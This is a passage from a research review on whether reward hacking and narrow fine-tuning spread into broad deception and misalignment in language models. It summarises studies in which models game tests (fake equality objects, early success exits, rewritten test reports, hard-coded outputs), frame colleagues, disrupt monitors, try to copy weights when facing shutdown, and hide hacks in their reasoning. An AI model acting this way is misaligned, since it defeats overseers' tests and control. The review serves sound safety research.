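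More hacks favor the local rule here only because the two explanations predict different rates of hacking. Each further hack multiplies the odds of the deceptive writer against the local rule by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the deceptive writer also hacked 90% of the time, further hacks would not change the odds, and with the less familiar local rule the deceptive writer's probability would stay at 67%. Examples from other contexts could still distinguish the two. If the deceptive writer answered honestly 70% of the time in ordinary conversation and the local rule predicted honest answers there 99% of the time, ten honest answers would lower the 67% to about 6%. A few varied examples may therefore distinguish the explanations better than a million near-identical hacks.

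On this account, emergent misalignment after thousands of examples suggests that the networks either had no local explanation that fitted the training data well, or also had a villainous character that fitted it equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

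Fine-tuning only partly resembles updating by Bayes' rule. A network keeps no list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. Marks and colleagues consider the claim that fine-tuning is strictly Bayesian updating somewhat too strong for the evidence. Bayesian updating can only shift belief among hypotheses already on the list, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to acquire new abilities.

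The comparison fits RL even less well because the model produces its own training data. If every answer earned the same reward, the updates would cancel out on average, so the model learns from differences in reward rather than from the hacks alone. Nothing in the worked example corresponds to the size of a reward. The order of events also matters in RL, whereas a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whichever example comes first. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a model that is penalized for a certain hack early in training and stops trying it. The model therefore never finds a subtler version of the hack that would have earned more reward than honest work.

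### A collection of tricks

The argument that reward builds a toolkit of separate tricks also starts from what training does to a network, but reaches a narrower conclusion:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded answer, in the kind of situation where they occurred.
2. A collection of habits, each suited to one kind of situation, can earn as much reward as a general aim.
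3. Reward therefore gives a model no need to acquire a general aim of deceiving people, and its deception may consist of tricks that stay near the situations that produced them.

Turner defends the first premise with a robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens something like "if rubbish is in view, grab it". It does not make the robot care about the reward, because thoughts about reward played no part in picking up the rubbish. For the coding model, this suggests a habit like "if the function looks too hard and the tests are visible, copy the expected outputs". But Turner admits to not having analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model, the case that matters most here. In such a model, the computations that led to the hack may include a general representation of deceiving, in which case the first premise supports concept reuse.

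*The behavioral selection model* calls a collection of context-specific tricks a kludge. In one example, from research at Anthropic, a model pursued reward hacks when coding and behaved well in chat. The essay's main reason to doubt that a large collection would last is that none of the tricks fits an unfamiliar training task. If the model also has some general tendency to look for whatever will score well, that tendency earns reward in the new task and grows stronger, while each trick is strengthened only in the tasks it fits. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, one habit for each may be enough to earn nearly full reward.

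The toolkit view makes the testable prediction that cheating transfers more widely when it is trained on more varied tasks. Suppose two models perform the same number of rewarded hacks, one on a single kind of coding test and the other across coding, spreadsheets, web searches and customer service. The first should mostly cheat on similar tests, while the second should be much more likely to cheat on a fifth kind of task. Character inference might predict the same result, since varied cheating is better evidence that the model is a cheat. Looking at behavior other than cheating would help to distinguish the two views. A bad character would give the second model a reason to be cruel or to lie when no score is at stake, whereas a general habit of seeking high scores would give it little reason to do either.

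A habit confined to one context can still be complex. Marks and colleagues describe a possible router, a crude mechanism that learns which character to use in each situation because doing so earns reward. Such a network might use a thoroughly deceptive character whenever it detects an automatic grader and an honest one everywhere else. Su and colleagues built something similar by fine-tuning models on 500 harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The bad character appeared with the trigger and stayed close to its usual low level without it.

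*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in use. A test of the toolkit view must therefore use situations where the local trick and the general tendency would produce different answers.

### A falsehood learned as a rule

A model trained to make false statements may not represent this as deception. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, distinguish two things that training on falsehoods could teach. A model could learn behaviour that it represents as sneaky or forbidden, or it could learn a mapping from certain questions to certain false answers without representing this as wrongdoing. If training teaches only the mapping, it strengthens no representation of deceiving and gives little evidence that the speaker is dishonest. The falsehoods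 should then spread only to inputs that resemble the training questions.

Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A user named Bob would get the right answers, and Alice presumably would too if she left out her name.

Rewarding a false answer could also teach a model a false belief. *The behavioral selection model* notes that a model which loses reward for refusing to copy expected outputs might come to believe that its developers want copied outputs, without acquiring a wish to cheat. That model would stop copying as soon as the developers convinced it otherwise, while a model with a habit of gaming tests would probably continue, so correcting the belief is a useful way to tell them apart.

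The most direct test of the mapping view is to compare training on false answers with training on true answers of the same form. If the view is right, both should have the same effect on honesty in distant tasks, and Africa and Pfau found that they usually did. The framing of the falsehoods should also matter little. Telling the model that a false answer is part of a game could remove an implication of bad character, but on the mapping view the training carries no such implication.

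The mapping view fits isolated wrong answers better than the coding model's message to its user. The model wrote that message just after writing code to copy the expected outputs, so the text it was continuing contained evidence that the function did not work. After pretraining on so many stories about liars, the network probably has some representation of what such a message hides. The mapping view is also less likely when the reward comes from a reviewer who asks different questions each time. A fixed rule soon fails against such a reviewer, and only false reports consistent with what the reviewer already knows keep earning reward.

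## Experiments that train by example

Most of the evidence on how bad behaviour spreads in language models comes from supervised fine-tuning, which bears only indirectly on reward-trained deception because the example answers earn no reward. Fine-tuning on examples pushes the model towards every one of them, including those it would never have produced itself, whereas RL can strengthen only what the model already tries. The model also gets no reward for fooling anyone with the false answers it learns to imitate, so they are not functional deception in the strict sense. But both methods adjust the same weights, and supervised fine-tuning lets an experimenter specify the bad behaviour exactly and change one feature of it at a time.

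### Insecure code and its aftermath

This line of work began with *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw the user didn't ask for and gives no warning (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The examples contain no false statement, but a programmer who did this on purpose would be hiding something.

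The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article (2026), the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The questions included how to make a quick buck and what the model would ask for if it could have one wish. In some answers, the model proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

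Neither of two control datasets made the model broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code, and in the other, users asked for the insecure code as teaching material. Training on code, even insecure code, was therefore not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a newer model, GPT-4.1, trained on the teaching dataset did misbehave when prompts resembled that data, a case of conditional misalignment.

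One referee, whose report is in the *Peer Review File* that Nature published, was hard to persuade. The 20% rate came from eight questions. It was lower on 48 further questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, at about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The referee also asked for a control with harmless code full of words like "exploit" and "payload", and suspected that the fine-tuning had only undone the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

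*An Emergent Mirage* contains some evidence against the suspicion that a broadly misaligned model has merely stopped refusing harmful requests. It describes an experiment in which fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice made it broadly misaligned. The model showed no strong change on a standard test of willingness to help with harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to innocent questions, which would not be expected if it had only stopped refusing.

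The same paper, *An Emergent Mirage*, is also the most direct challenge to how robust the effect is. The misaligned model recovered after only about 40 safe examples, largely because of their length. The recovered model at first stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, but that resistance also disappeared once the safe and risky answers were equally long. The paper concludes that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, and says explicitly that the effect is not absent. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of advice. It undermines claims about easy recovery more than the original finding, which the experiments reproduced.

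In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) confirm that surface form matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises in which a function returned the harmful recommendation, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. The code versions produced less misalignment than the conversational ones, with an average difference of 52.5%. The likely reason is that the conversational training data was more similar to the test questions, which were also conversational.

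Li and colleagues also measured that closeness directly. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity on 822 real chatbot prompts and used it to calculate how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model grade how harmful its answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. This looks like the generalization gradient Guttman and Kalish found in pigeons, with distance measured inside the learner, as Shepard proposed.

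The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the strength of the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the network layer with the best fit, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets, the prompts nearest the training data were also the most open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The fourth dataset, insecure code, did not have this problem and still showed the gradient. So emergent misalignment can spread to other subjects and still weaken with distance from the training data. A rate measured on eight conversational questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it summarises a contract.

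### Cheating that harms nobody

Developers rarely train a model on sabotaged code, but they do accidentally reward models for gaming the scoring. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to imitate harmless hacks would have similar effects. The dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each one, the user asks for something like a poem, an email or a simple function and says how they will score it, for example by counting polite phrases or running a few unit tests. The assistant replies with poor work that scores well. The researchers removed dialogues in which the assistant lied or gave harmful advice, so the remaining ones show cheating without deception, and the user could see exactly what the assistant was optimising for.

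The fine-tuned models cheated in new ways. When offered a choice of graders, they favoured those likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write their own scoring function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. GPT-4.1 also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games played through a computer terminal, even when nobody suggested it. To cheat, it had to read the chess engine's code, find a weakness and alter files to fake a win, none of which the training examples showed. Training seems to have made the model more willing to cheat but no more skilled at it, because its success rate when told to cheat fell from 27% before training to 8% afterwards.

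GPT-4.1 also became more broadly misaligned. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its weights when told it would be shut down. Such answers were generally less common than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice, though attempts to avoid shutdown were more common. So training on a dataset that contains neither harm nor lies can still produce the fourth kind of spread, broad ill will.

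When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the coding hacks alone, it did not become broadly misaligned. That required hacks on other tasks, such as overoptimised poetry. Character inference could explain this, since someone who games every kind of assignment looks worse than someone who only games unit tests. Alternatively, the conversational tasks may have been closer to the conversational test questions, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. The coding result may offer developers only limited reassurance because, as the researchers caution, companies also train models on tasks without automatic tests.

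### Tests of honesty itself

Praise for dictators is a poor measure of deception because a model could offer it sincerely. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two tests designed to measure honesty. MASK uses a plain question to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise, for example by having it sell a product that investigators have found to contain harmful substances. DeceptionBench compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer.

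One experiment compared copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on wrong maths, bad medical advice or insecure code with copies trained on correct versions of the same material. On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 34.3 after wrong maths and 56.9 after correct maths. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On another part, which asks for disinformation, insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong maths raised it. Under pressure, the models trained on flawed material often contradicted their own earlier answers, though not on every test.

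In the best-known result, Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data at a ratio of 1%, or about 100 bad answers to 10,000 good ones. The honesty of Qwen2.5-7B, another of Alibaba's models, fell 25% below the original model's and more than 30% below that of a copy trained on the ordinary data alone. Llama's honesty fell by 8%. They reported general ability only for mixtures of 5% and above, where it hardly changed, so confusion is an unlikely cause.

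The DeceptionBench results are less convincing. With 2% bad data, Qwen's reported deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%. Those percentages imply a test of about 180 scenarios, so deceptive answers rose from roughly 34 to 41, a difference chance could easily produce. In Llama, a 5% mixture gave a lower deception rate (21.1%) than ordinary data alone (25.7%). The finding that 1% is enough therefore rests mainly on one small model and one part of MASK.

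Another experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to reward, because users' approval selected the training data. Language models played people seeking help from an AI therapist. Some were well-meaning, while others, the "biased" users, had a harmful wish, such as to start binge drinking again. Each simulated user rated the conversation, and the assistant then trained on the 10,000 highest-rated ones. The assistant was deceptive in 27.9% of DeceptionBench scenarios after training with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, and 36.5% with only biased users. The step to 10% is within the noise, but the rise across the whole range is more persuasive. The assistant learned to please people with harmful wishes in therapy conversations, and its answers also became somewhat less honest on a different test.

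Training data can also change honesty by describing a character outright. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to answer personality questionnaires as an extreme scorer would. Psychologists use the term Dark Triad for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a taste for strategic manipulation). The Machiavellian dataset contained only 36 items, each answered with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

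The models then took a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training data, and scored higher on all three traits. They also played a game in which lying would earn them more and the other player less. Untrained models lied in an average of 1.03 out of three trials, and models trained on all three traits lied in 1.44. Those models also endorsed harmful acts in 44.3% of moral dilemmas where the harm served no greater good, up from 22.3%.

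It is hard to say how much of this is dishonesty, because every lie in the game was profitable and a greedier model would lie more even if it had no preference for lying itself. When the truth helped the other player and reduced the model's payoff little or not at all, the model told the truth an average of 2.31 times out of three, compared with 2.41 before training. The narcissistic versions fell further, though, to 1.81. The tests also resembled the training in form, because the models answered with a number or a choice and never had to make up a cover story.

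### Examples in a prompt

A model may pick up bad behaviour from examples without any training. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when they put insecure code in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) did find it when they gave models from four families examples from several narrow domains. With 16 narrow examples in the prompt, between 1% and 24% of answers to unrelated, harmless questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. In some cases, two examples were enough to produce misaligned answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible. Instructions to put safety first lowered the rate, and instructions to follow the context closely raised it.

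Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the conversation. But models can still generalise from narrow examples to broad misbehaviour just by reading them, which suggests that the connection existed before fine-tuning. If an AI agent cheats once in a long session, the record of it in the transcript could make the agent more likely to misbehave later in that session.

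Prompting and fine-tuning do not give quite the same result. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models told to be evil and models shown eight evil answers in the prompt. Only the fine-tuned models consistently became less harmful as the questions moved away from the insecure code. The instruction to be evil produced no such gradient on average, but the average (−0.08) is not very informative because individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Li and colleagues take this difference as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil character. The data also fit a milder conclusion, that fine-tuning ties the character to the kind of text the model was trained on.

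### False reasoning that changed little

Africa and Pfau obtained the strongest negative result. They wanted falsehoods that a model would produce naturally, so they used its own mistakes. They gave 400 blog posts by writers of known gender to Qwen 2.5 32B and told it to argue for one firm conclusion about whether each writer was male or female. It was wrong 29% of the time, often after fluent reasoning. With better questioning, the researchers got the right answer about 80% of the time, so some of the model's wrong conclusions contradicted information it had.

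The false training data came from two methods, each with a matching true version. The first separated the model's wrong transcripts from its right ones. The second took the 284 correct transcripts and reversed only the last line, so that an argument for a female author ended with "male".

The main test, which did not involve blogs, asked 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese state censors. Another model judged how far each answer adopted the Communist Party's framing or avoided the subject. Training reduced the Party's framing by about 14 percentage points in all four versions, whether the labels were true or false. The same held for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Without the versions with true labels, the researchers might have wrongly concluded that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. RL, with another model scoring the answers, produced much the same pattern.

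Perhaps the model had not known that its answers were false. To address this possibility, Africa and Pfau sampled 16 answers to each post and picked out 34 that were persuasive but wrong. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activity. For those 34 wrong answers, the probe recovered the author's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers had the largest effect of any version and was the only one to increase the Party's framing. But the model did no worse on MASK, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on this version. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect either.

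These results argue against the idea that any gap between what a network represents and what it writes will make it lie in general. They are weaker evidence that knowing lies stay confined to the training context, because 34 examples is very few compared with Betley and colleagues' 6,000. A probe also shows only that information is present in the network. The model may never have used that information to form a view about the author, in which case its wrong answer was closer to a bad guess than to a lie.

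### Wrong answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that what a model learns from false answers depends heavily on how wrong they are, which would be surprising if falsehoods taught only a mapping from questions to wrong answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five grades of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one from the worst grade had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

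Training on the mildest maths errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of Betley-style questions, and training on the worst led to more than 60%. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the base rate. In each of the four subjects, the lower the probability the original model gave the training answers, the more misaligned it became. Two other models showed a similar relationship. After training, the first model wrote the wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The link between probability and misalignment may explain why Su and colleagues saw almost no misalignment from answers that were simply incorrect, if their model had found those answers fairly probable before training.

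Very wrong answers also differ from mild ones in what they imply about the speaker. Someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is obviously not trying to help, so the result could come from that implication instead of from any conflict with the model's own knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues partly separated these explanations by teaching the model false versions of 12 recent facts in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a consistent world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so neither dataset mentioned lying.

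Both datasets made the model state the falsehood, but for 11 of the 12 facts, the one describing a consistent world caused less misalignment than the one with bare assertions. Among models trained on the bare assertions, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly a probe still favoured the true fact. These results don't prove that the conflict between the falsehood and the true fact causes the misalignment, because the two datasets also differed in wording, and a flat, unexplained falsehood may itself sound more like a lie.

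This gives one way to reconcile the broad and the narrow results. A capable model could recognise the insecure code, the bad medical advice and the hacked poems as worse than answers it could easily have given, and some also read as sneaky or harmful. A wrong guess about a blogger's gender is different, because the truth was uncertain and the model had usually argued its way to the false conclusion. Like the consistent world, that argument may have given the model a reason to accept the falsehood. The reversed transcripts don't fit this explanation as well, because their last line contradicted the argument and still nothing spread. Perhaps a single word at the end of a long argument was too little to have an effect.

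Absurd maths produced broad effects, so harm and concealment are not necessary for them, though both may well strengthen them. The coding model's false report of success falls somewhere between these cases. It conflicts with the code the model has just written, and the conversation contains no innocent explanation for it. On Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' account, that should make the model's dishonesty spread widely. But its training examples are all in code and all of one kind, and in the experiments by Li and Taylor, misalignment spread least under those conditions.

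## Experiments that reward cheating on tasks

RL experiments come closer to the original question than experiments that train by example, because reward makes the cheating more common, as it did in the coding model. Their results are also less consistent.

In an early test, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks, each with a more serious way to cheat than the last. The series began with flattery and led up to a task in which a model could tamper with its own reward. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), models that had learned the milder ways to cheat went on to more severe ones without being trained on them, and standard safety training didn't prevent this. The tampering was rare, so the experiment is better evidence that models can make this step than that they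 usually do.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then used the company's own production coding tasks. According to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained on invented documents about reward hacks learned to use the hacks, then showed strong misalignment on every evaluation, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Misalignment also appeared when a prompt described the hacks instead of the documents. Anthropic released neither the model nor the tasks, so outside researchers had to rebuild the experiment from publicly available parts.

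### A reproduction with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom ran an experiment of this kind in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), whose developers publish every stage of training, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were competitive programming problems, chosen to be so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

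Most of the reward depended on passing the tests, and three hacks could pass them without solving the task. A program could return an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, exit with the code for success before any test ran, or add a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed".

The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described all three hacks in plain English and told the model not to use them, so using any hack meant disobeying the instructions. In the document setting, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trained each model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks. They then taught the model to follow instructions and began RL without mentioning hacks in the prompt. They also trained control copies with the same RL but with the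 hacks disabled.

All four models learned to hack in most of the prompted runs. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

To measure what else had changed, Golechha and colleagues used four of Anthropic's six evaluations: the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, some questions about AI alignment, a scenario in which the model could disrupt a monitoring system, and one in which it could frame a colleague. They dropped an evaluation that asked models about their goals, because the original grader tended to mark a model as misaligned for replying that it had none. They also dropped one involving an offer written in a cipher, which most open models could not read. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers and flagged only those that showed clear ill intent, such as power-seeking or deliberate harm. It counted confused or evasive answers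 as aligned.

The results varied widely across tests and runs. One Olmo 7B run in the document setting framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but disrupted the monitor in only 4% and gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of the open-ended questions and 5.5% of the alignment questions. A second run that differed only in its random seed framed the colleague in 39% of trials, and the two Olmo 32B runs did so in 25% and 15%. In the prompted setting, GPT-OSS-20B instead disrupted the monitor in 18% of trials and framed the colleague in 4%. Misaligned answers to the open-ended questions stayed below 5% in every run for which Golechha and colleagues list separate rates.

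Comparison with the control copies shows how much of this came from rewarding the hacks. In the document setting, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned overall than its control. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The rate of framing a colleague rose significantly in both Olmo models. In the prompted setting, GPT-OSS-120B barely differed from its control.

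Before any RL, the documents raised overall misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, whereas Anthropic had reported no such rise in its model. Anyone comparing the finished model with the original would therefore have attributed some of the documents' effect to reward.

The headline scores understate the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues report 12.8% for the worst Olmo 7B run in the document setting. That equals the sum of the rates on the four evaluations they kept divided by six, as if the model had scored zero on the two they discarded. Dividing by four gives 19%. Nearly all of the misalignment came from one scenario, which neither average shows.

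Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Its overall misalignment rose by about 4%, mostly on tests other than the open-ended questions. When the same model learned to hack, it scored between 5.6% and 6.4% in the three main settings. So for this model, reward produced roughly as much misalignment as imitation did, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is an increase and the others are totals.

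RL often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model's word choices, and the size of this penalty changed what the Olmo models wrote about their own cheating. With a larger penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, even though the instructions required the reasoning to match the answer. Without the penalty, they more often discussed the hack openly. A plausible cause is that changing a long passage of reasoning adds more penalty than changing a few lines of code, so the models can earn the reward with the least penalty by keeping the old reasoning and changing only the answer.

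The penalty may also have reduced misalignment. In one pair of Olmo 32B runs that differed only in the penalty, overall misalignment was 8.6% without it and 4.4% with it. In Olmo 7B, where the penalty was smaller, the figures were 4.0% and 4.3%. Golechha and colleagues treat the effect on reasoning as preliminary because they compared only two pairs of runs closely.

They also tested one of the more misaligned Olmo 32B models with a sentence added to the prompt. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. The effect was small and they tested only one model this way, but the result raises the possibility that some low scores reflect a model detecting that it is being tested.

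### Varied hacks and no hints

Yudelson and Ivanov removed the hints, so their models, GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2.5, had to discover the hacks during RL. The tasks were also more varied. Some came from existing coding benchmarks, and others were built so that no single trick would always work.

In one set of tasks, the tests had only one thing in common, which was that each ran as a command and signalled success with its exit code. Yudelson and Ivanov expected models to need a new hack each time, but both GPT-OSS and Kimi found a universal one. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always signals success. The universal hack never became the usual method, though. GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi mostly hard-coded the expected outputs, just as the imaginary coding model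 did.

The two models also differed in how openly they cheated. GPT-OSS often thought about the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then planned a hack at length. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi state that it was about to cheat, even when its hack took several steps.

The cheating spread to tasks the models had not trained on. The trained models tried to hack more often than the untrained versions, and succeeded more often, on the School of Reward Hacks tasks from Taylor and colleagues, on ImpossibleBench (coding tasks that measure how readily a model exploits the tests), and in a chess game against a strong engine. In another unfamiliar task, a model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was supposed to have. Hacking on this task rose steadily as RL continued on the other tasks. The model also cheated in a way Yudelson and Ivanov had not planned,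 by doing long calculations before the timer started and reusing the results afterward.

But the hacking spread unevenly. Yudelson and Ivanov expected the trained models to hack one held-out task every time because it closely resembled the training tasks, but the models often failed to. In a maze task, a model could have found an exploit by searching the computer's files for the code that computed the reward. It rarely looked, but it succeeded when it did. The models tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop.

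*The behavioral selection model* predicted that a general tendency to seek high scores would win out over separate tricks. If it had, the models should have improved fairly evenly on all tasks where the score could be gamed. Yudelson and Ivanov instead saw large gains on some tasks and little on others, and conclude that the models had learned a broad set of hacks and a mild preference for using them. They add that the models may have lacked the skill to do better, and that a small penalty on long answers may have discouraged exploration.

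Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond cheating. The models gave misaligned answers to about 1% of the Betley questions and scored about zero on Anthropic's six evaluations, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as its untrained version also did. Petri, an automated auditing tool, detected no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also talked with the models at various stages and noticed nothing misaligned. But when they fine-tuned the same two models on examples, as Betley and colleagues had done, both became broadly misaligned.

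They then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a notice to the prompt partway through training, stating that hacking was profoundly unsafe and "one of the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model". If training works by implying something about the speaker's character, a model that keeps cheating after such a notice should become much more misaligned. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and after about 50 steps the misalignment scores had hardly changed. But the models had already learned to hack before the notice appeared, and they never mentioned it in their reasoning. They may have learned to ignore the notice, in which case it couldn't change what hacking implied about their character.

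### The results side by side

Some models barely learn to cheat under RL. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The problem descriptions contain clues to the exploits, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. EleutherAI tried many forms of RL on two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and both learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to.

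The table compares these results with those of the two studies above. The Olmo rows and the GPT-OSS rows with hints describe the British runs. The rates for prompted Olmo and GPT-OSS-20B come from the most misaligned runs, so they are closer to an upper limit than an average. "General questions" are those from Betley and colleagues.

| Model | Hints about the hacks | Kinds of hack | Amount of RL | What spread |
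|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Documents or prompt | Three, in production tasks | Few details public | Misalignment on every evaluation |
| Olmo 3 7B | Prompt | Three | Until hacking peaked | Framing a colleague 18%, general questions 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Documents | Three | Until hacking peaked | Framing 39–65%, general questions 2.5–3.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Documents and prompt | Three | Until hacking peaked | Framing 44–71%, general questions 3–4% |
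| Olmo 3 32B | Prompt | Three | Until hacking peaked | Framing 27%, disrupting a monitor 7%, general questions 1% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Documents | Three | Until hacking peaked | Framing 15–25%, disrupting a monitor 9–15%, general questions 2–3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | Three | Until hacking peaked | Disrupting a monitor 18%, framing 4%, general questions 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompt | Three | Hacking inconsistent | Little beyond the control |
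| GPT-OSS, both sizes | Documents | Three | Never learned to hack | No hacking to spread |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | Many, nearly all in software | Extended, with a changing mix of tasks | Cheating on unfamiliar tasks, misalignment near 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | Many, nearly all in software | As above, but less successful | Cheating on unfamiliar tasks, misalignment near 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Disguised clues in the problem descriptions | 26 | Many variations | Hacking itself barely appeared |

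Some accounts describe the spread of reward hacking in much stronger terms. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "highly generalizable". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained on four "vulnerability games", small tasks with deliberate loopholes, carried their exploits over to new tasks. The exploits could also be taught to other models. The table supports such claims about cheating, with exceptions such as Qwen, but gives much less support to the idea that cheating leads to general misconduct.

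### Why the results differ

The choice of model helps explain why the results differ. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model used in both the British study and Yudelson and Ivanov's, and it showed little or no misalignment in either. The high misalignment figures in the British study come mostly from Olmo. Golechha and colleagues could not get GPT-OSS-120B to hack consistently, which weakens the comparison, but Yudelson and Ivanov did and still found little or no misalignment.

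Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of model is the main explanation, since both of their models became misaligned through imitation. But such models may still resist RL, which can strengthen only answers that a model already produces. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this by rewarding 11 models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for harmful choices. Earlier safety training helped protect the models from misalignment when they learned only from their own answers, as is usual in RL, but not when they learned from answers produced elsewhere.

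The training a model received before the experiment therefore matters. OpenAI had finished training the GPT-OSS models, including safety training, before the British researchers began, whereas the Olmo versions had received much less training after pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that rewarding OpenAI models for wrong answers caused more misalignment in versions without safety training. Finished training does not protect a model completely, since GPT-OSS-20B still disrupted the monitor in 18% of trials.

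Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found emergent misalignment "far from universal" across 12 open models, even with training by example.

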